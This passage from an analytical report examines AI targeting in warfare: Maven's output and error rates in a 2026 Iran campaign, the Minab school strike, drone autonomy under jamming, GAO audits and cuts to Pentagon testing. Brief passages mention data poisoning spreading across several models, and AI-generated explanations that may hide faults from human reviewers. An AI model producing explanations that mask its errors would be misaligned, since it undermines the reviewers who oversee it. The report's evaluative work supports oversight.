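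The total for the first 38 days comes from the government. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House accounting of 8 April that lists more than 13,000 targets. War on the Rocks attributes 13,000 "strikes" to Pentagon data. Targets and strikes are different counts, because a large base may take ten strikes and a radar one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) places the 13,000 at the one-month mark, which is probably too early, since the administration was still claiming 11,000 on the 32nd day.

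The figures are otherwise consistent. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026). This agreement makes the order of magnitude credible but does not independently confirm it, because outside analysts depend heavily on the military's own announcements.

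Claims about how much Maven increased output vary far more than the counts of targets.

| Source of the claim | What it compares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| War on the Rocks | Tempo of the opening phase against Iraq in 2003 | More than 2-fold |
| CSIS | Targets in the first 24 hours against what was possible before Maven | 10-fold |
| O'Callaghan, relayed by Hvylya | Staff needed to plan a war the size of Iraq | 10-fold |
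| Probasco | Staff of a targeting cell, exercise against war | 100-fold |
| Sankar, quoted by Democracy Now! | Working time per target | At least 1,300-fold |

All five measure output, not how many targets were correct or what the strikes achieved. The same is true of the 5,000 targets a day that the programme is said to have reached, according to War on the Rocks. At the campaign's average pace, the armed forces would have needed two weeks to strike one day's 5,000 targets.

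### Known error rates

The only public figures comparing Maven's accuracy with that of human analysts date from 2024. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported and Military Times cited.

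The same corps supplied both the claim of a hundredfold saving in staff and the evidence that the software was less accurate than its analysts, and both can be true. If analysts label 100 objects in an hour and the software labels 1,000, then at the 2024 rates the analysts get 84 right and 16 wrong, while the software gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The software finds about seven times as many real targets, but somebody has to remove 25 times as many errors.

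The score covers single objects in images, while a strike also depends on other intelligence and a human decision, so it does not imply that 40 per cent of the targets struck in Iran were wrong. Many of the targets were fixed installations that analysts had listed long before the war, so no detector had to find them. The software has also changed since 2024. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" its performance has improved dramatically, but gives no new accuracy figure.

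A system's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a figure. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the result, attributed the errors to unsuitable training data and called the program "confidently wrong". Under the earlier rule for passing on alerts, a commander would have accepted nearly everything it proposed.

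### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while other counts exceed 170. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guards compound, and US databases still listed the site as military.

Most of what is known about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Several outlets carried or summarised that reporting in September, so their articles should count as one source. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate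 from the main targeting database. The New York Times had earlier found that the targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images unless the officials' images were somewhat older or less detailed.

Faster target preparation made the old data more dangerous. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays that staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, and that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

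No one from the teams that assess risks to civilians reviewed the site. In February the defence secretary had cut staff at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90 per cent and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times.

Whether AI caused the strike is contested. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible, and former officers told Semafor that people were to blame. The officials who spoke in September listed overreliance on AI among several causes. These accounts can all be true if the software never misread an image of the school but staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. This would differ from the automation-bias experiments described earlier, which measured whether people accept a machine's wrong answer, because some staff at Minab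 apparently treated the absence of a warning as an answer.

All three demands apply here too. The world had changed and the data had not, which is distribution shift without any attacker. The volume of targets outran the people who could check them, and users misunderstood what the system did. A requirement could address the first problem directly:

> The system shall block approval of a strike on any fixed site until an analyst has examined an image of it less than 90 days old.

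Checking 1,000 sites at an assumed 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or 21 analysts working one 12-hour shift. That is a small effort for an operation planned in advance. The rule would not help where cloud hides the site or a building looks the same after its use changes, but this school had a playing field and a wall.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The White House dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. By September the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

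### What to do with the time saved

The US military values the system mainly for its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI tools let leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Klare summarises the military's case as being that rapid strikes disable Iran's forces and keep them from recovering. If a missile launcher drives away after 20 minutes, staff can target it only if they decide in less time than that.

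Supporters also argue that the older process wasted analysts' time. Cukor told an interviewer that analysts had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Copying coordinates between systems can introduce errors, so a single system could make targeting more accurate as well as faster.

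Whether it does depends on how commanders use the saved time. Suppose a batch of targets takes 100 hours, split as Cukor describes into 97 hours of gathering and three of analysis, and software cuts the gathering to 9.7 hours. The staff can process the same batch and spend 90 hours on analysis, or keep analysis at three hours per batch and complete almost eight batches in the same 100 hours. If the share of errors stays the same, the second choice produces almost eight times as many wrong targets. The order for an overwhelming assault on Iran pushed the staff towards producing more targets.

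Critics doubt that human review can remain meaningful at such volumes. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House warned that approval could become "a mere formality". Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including rejections, according to Probasco. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also questioned what the strikes achieve, telling O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. This is strong evidence against treating 13,000 targets as a measure of success, but weak evidence against Maven, because the outcome of a war also depends on its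 aims, the enemy's resilience and other factors, and nobody can observe the same campaign at a slower pace.

### Camouflage and jamming in Ukraine

Iran could not hide its fixed bases, whereas both armies in Ukraine have had years to learn what the other's drones can see. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. He considered automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles have to leave cover. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet said a human operator always makes the final decision to strike.

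A system that fails on most targets can still be worth having when jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. Suppose, with invented figures, that jamming breaks the link on 80 per cent of flights, that a pilot with a working link hits 60 per cent of the time, and that a drone without a link always misses. The overall hit rate is then 12 per cent. If software can capture 45 per cent of targets when the link fails and hit two-thirds of those, it hits on 30 per cent of the jammed flights, and the overall rate triples to 36 per cent.

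The hit rate reported for the same software depends on which flights are counted. A manufacturer could claim 67 per cent by counting only captured targets, while a brigade that counts every jammed flight would record 30 per cent. Matviyuk's estimate deserves some trust because he was admitting a weakness in his own industry's products. But he did not give the number of flights or define "capture", so his estimate cannot be treated as a measured rate. In a fair comparison, the same crews would attack similar targets under the same jamming, with the software switched on for a random half of the flights.

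Measured rates also become outdated as the enemy adapts. A weapon that compares its camera image with stored pictures of an aircraft can fail if ground crews change the aircraft's outline, and a decoy with the right outline can attract it. Changing the outline may take an hour, but the attacker must notice the extra misses, work out whether altered targets, jamming or bad weather caused them, and then collect new pictures and retrain the system.

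### Why accuracy stays hidden

To estimate how often a targeting system is wrong, outsiders need to know how many targets it proposed, how many of those targets humans approved, and what was at each location when the missile arrived. The US government has published the number of targets struck in Iran, by broad category, and has claimed that all were legitimate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. Without a list of the strikes Maven supported, outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes.

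Research on earlier campaigns has the same problem. Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced Maven there, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But the share of strikes that used Maven is secret, so comparing the periods before and after its introduction cannot separate its effect from other changes in the campaign, such as more raids or different rules for opening fire.

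The errors that become public are unusual. A missile strike on a school in a town leaves fragments, photographs and grieving families, and reporters could match the Minab fragments to a weapon that Iran does not possess. People outside the military may never learn that a strike on an empty warehouse was meant for an arms depot. Known cases therefore give a minimum number of errors but are little help in estimating the rate. Secrecy can also make the military's record look worse, because it hides any strikes that staff cancelled after the software flagged a civilian building.

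Patriot's 2003 record is more informative because the aircraft it shot down in error were friendly, and air forces notice when their aircraft fail to return. Britain had its own reason to investigate the loss of its Tornado. Its board had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary 14 months later. However, the Defense Science Board's full report remained classified, and two errors in 11 engagements are compatible with a long-run error rate of about 2 to 52 per cent.

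The Pentagon could narrow the uncertainty about Iran without revealing its sources. Inspectors with the necessary clearances could pick 299 of the 13,000 targets at random, establish what each one was and publish only the number of mistakes. As with the 299 trucks in the first section, finding no mistakes would support an error rate below 1 per cent, which could still mean almost 130 wrong targets.

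## Audits and surveys of defence organisations

Inspectors checking 299 targets would need training, complete records and independence from the people who chose the targets. The tests and monitoring in the earlier sections have similar requirements. Auditors can find out whether a defence organisation meets them, mostly by reading its documents and interviewing its officials. They can establish that a post is empty or a policy is missing, but not how often a detector misses a truck, and a fully staffed office can still buy a detector that performs badly.

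The most detailed recent audits of military AI come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

### Missing staff and uncollected lessons

In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300, and surveyed an official from each. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, KJZZ reported. This figure is hard to interpret, because a team that found no risks may have a safe system or may not have looked. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. This is more worrying, because engineers have to design the logging for monitoring in advance, although some of the projects were at an early stage. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a share of anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent across all projects.

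Officials told GAO they wanted more help from people who know the department's guidelines on responsible AI. The division that provides this help had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). If those three people divided their time equally among 300 projects, each project would get about 18 hours a year. The division's working council, where officials compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete.

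GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon also could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that need AI skills. It had defined AI work roles but had not yet marked them in its personnel databases. Without those records, it cannot forecast how many AI testers it will need.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, such as which contract terms secured the right to data or to proper testing. GAO found only that internal policies did not require agencies to collect such lessons, although ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* states that the policies bar them from doing so. In some cases companies offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for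 it, which leaves testers with little to test against except the seller's own description.

GAO also reviewed the policies for testing weapons in general and recommended that the Pentagon and the armed services involve testers in planning each purchase, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views.

| GAO review | Recommendations | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce, 2023 | 3 | Two open and one partly addressed in September 2025 |
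| Weapon testing policies | 13 | Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one |
| AI acquisitions, April 2026 | 4, one of them for the Pentagon | All four agencies agreed |
| Responsible AI, October 2026 | 2 | Pentagon agreed but had implemented neither by 22 October |

The two open workforce recommendations are that the Pentagon put somebody in charge of identifying its AI staff and that it set a timetable. In October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to do both.

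The number of open recommendations is a poor measure of progress. GAO closed an earlier recommendation about the Pentagon's AI strategy after the department issued a new strategy in November 2023. Issuing a strategy is much easier than recruiting seven specialists, and it does not by itself improve any system.

### The cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983, oversees operational tests of major weapons. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered it to shrink at once. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cut with an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

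The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth cut the posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025, still 64 per cent fewer than the original 126.

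The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). These yearly figures contradict Breaking Defense, which gives 173 as the number before the cut. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

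Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, often in fields they did not know well, and mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Such a gap would matter for the truck detector, which runs on board the drone partly because of jamming. These staff have an interest in stressing their office's need for people, but the staffing figures support their account. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not confirm a case in which this had happened.

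Hegseth defended his wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is reasonable if slow purchasing leaves soldiers without equipment they need. But if a weapon reaches them untested, any fault that a test would have caught becomes an operational risk.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the weakening of the office "dangerous" and said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The cuts are expected to save about 0.4 per cent of that sum, so the office would need to prevent little waste to pay for itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that former senior officials objected mainly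 to losing independent scrutiny.

AI projects may be especially likely to escape the office's oversight. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to field equipment faster. The route lies outside the office's formal mandate, and the office's staff feared that the services could use it to avoid legally required tests. Software that changes every few months suits a fast route, though GAO does not say how many of the 110 programmes involve AI. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies. The cyber assessment programme recovered better, with nine posts in January 2026 compared with ten before the cut.

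### What the office still reports

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 28 evaluations of individual systems. The office assessed whether testing was adequate in 26 of them and judged it adequate in 62 per cent of those, a share similar to the previous nine years. This does not show that the cut was harmless, because the fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's order and teams had probably planned many of the tests before it.

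The office found 4 out of 11 systems (36 per cent) effective in operation, down from 53 per cent over the previous nine years. This drop could be chance, because with so few systems the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 69 per cent. In ten of the 28 evaluations, the office lacked the data to fully assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability.

The summary figures do not separate AI systems from other systems, so they give no rate of coverage for AI. The office says it completed a report for Congress on testing whether AI systems survive attack. It also lists AI among the fields in which the Pentagon needs to recruit and train testers.

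Its requests for better test ranges are more specific, and several would affect a test of the truck detector:

- Ranges should have enough movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys.
- They need more radio emitters, and a greater variety, to reproduce modern jamming.
- They need safe areas with radio frequencies and instruments for operating several unmanned systems together.

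The office also found that test plans often left out operating environments such as the Arctic and the tropics. A programme manager could write a sound requirement for finding disguised trucks in snow but have nowhere suitable to test whether a system meets it.

The office notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. They can show that an interface is exhausting, but they are a weak guide to performance. In the Navy's sonar experiment, detection stayed stable overnight while operators' confidence ratings became less reliable. Testers should therefore combine questionnaires with planted errors.

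In 2026 the office put its reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a real danger, because details that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, and a shorter public version could leave out sensitive details and still include the number of AI systems tested.

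### Approving software that keeps changing

An official has to authorise software as secure enough before it can run on a Pentagon network. War on the Rocks objects that this process treats AI like ordinary software that rarely changes. If authorisation takes 15 months and a supplier releases a new version every three months, the approved version will be five releases old when it is first used. Approving every update automatically would also be risky, because retraining can change a model's behaviour even when the surrounding code stays the same.

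Under continuous authorisation, approval remains valid only while monitoring shows that the system is within agreed limits. A supplier update to the truck detector could suspend approval until the new version passed a fixed set of tests. A sharp rise in the share of alerts that analysts dismiss could also suspend it. Congress has written continuous authorisation into law, along with reciprocity, in which one service accepts another's approval. War on the Rocks describes reciprocity as still largely aspirational.

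Continuous authorisation also needs people and software to do the monitoring. In a survey of Pentagon IT leaders, 41 per cent said they were deploying tools for continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*. Only 27 per cent of their organisations had approved rules for governing AI, and 37 per cent of the leaders named the difficulty of validating models on classified networks as a top technical obstacle. MeriTalk's summary does not give the number of respondents. The leaders were also assessing their own organisations, so the survey reports their opinions about productivity rather than measurements of it. Almost all of them (97 per cent) credited generative AI with measurable gains in productivity, although fewer than a quarter reported using AI at scale across their workflows.

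A security authorisation does not establish that a model's answers are correct. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, depending on the model. Staff work may be easier or harder than those questions, but operators need training to catch mistakes in fluently written answers. Without it, some will trust the model too much and others will refuse to use it.

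A survey that asks officers whether they trust AI cannot by itself show whether they trust it too much or too little. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time on one task and 50 per cent on another, a level of trust that is sensible for the first would be dangerous for the second. To measure trust calibration, researchers have to compare officers' answers or decisions with the system's actual error rate on the same task.

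Some of the delay comes from how armed forces are organised. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* applies Conway's law, which holds that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. If one office owns the truck footage, another buys the detector and a third trains the analysts, the people who rely on the detector's confidence score may never learn that its meaning has changed. The article recommends more flexible structures and cites Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which soldiers and civilian developers improved in short cycles. Delta is encouraging, but Ukraine was fighting for survival, and a peacetime ministry might not work as quickly with the same structure.

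### From one supplier to eight

On 1 May 2026 the number of companies whose frontier models the Pentagon authorised for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. The increase followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. When an armed force depends on a single supplier, a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a faulty update can disrupt every task that uses the model.

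Additional suppliers reduce that risk only if the force can switch between them. A replacement model may interpret the same instruction differently or make different mistakes, so testers have to evaluate it on the same tasks beforehand. If each of the eight companies released a new model every four months, the Pentagon would have 24 models a year to evaluate. The comparison of people and AI described earlier took the joint team alone about 330 working hours. Repeating it 24 times would take about 8,000 hours, a year's work for four to five full-time analysts, and would cover only one task. War on the Rocks found that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

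Using eight suppliers also does not provide eight independent safeguards, because developers train language models on much of the same public text, and a poisoned document could end up in the training data of several models.

Dependence extends to data. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts did not secure the rights. A unit that had filmed a new type of camouflage might be unable to give the footage to a rival company to retrain the detector. A contract can prevent this by giving the government the right to reuse the footage and labels, which is the kind of lesson GAO wanted agencies to collect.

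The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, also ordered an end to contracts with companies that restrict how the department can use their technology. The government has a serious argument for this, because a private company is not accountable to voters for decisions about war. War on the Rocks accepts that leaving such decisions to companies is problematic, but objects that the rule favours suppliers with fewer restrictions at a time when the department cannot independently verify what any supplier delivers.

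### Relying on the human check

LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a British commentary by Stuart Nelson, an innovation specialist, argues that having a person review a model's output is not enough to make a system secure. Organisations may be tempted to rely on such review when they cannot test a model thoroughly. But reviewers may be unable to keep up with a fast system, and they cannot correct a problem they do not see. For example, an analyst can reject decoys but cannot find a truck that triggered no alert. If reviewers ask for an explanation, an AI often generates that too, and the explanation may hide the original fault.

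The human check can also weaken over time. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* cites research in which people lost skill at tasks they frequently did with AI. In an older example from air defence, the Patriot operators lost practice at following ordinary air traffic. An organisation that relies on reviewers therefore has to give them regular practice without the software, so the software saves less staff time.

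Nelson offers no measurements. He still considers human oversight necessary for accountability, and thinks it works well for slow, low-risk tasks, such as much office work. An officer can be accountable for a decision without being able to detect every attack on the software behind it. If a programme names the analyst as its protection against a particular attack, testers should test the analyst and the detector together against that attack, and count the trucks that never triggered an alert.
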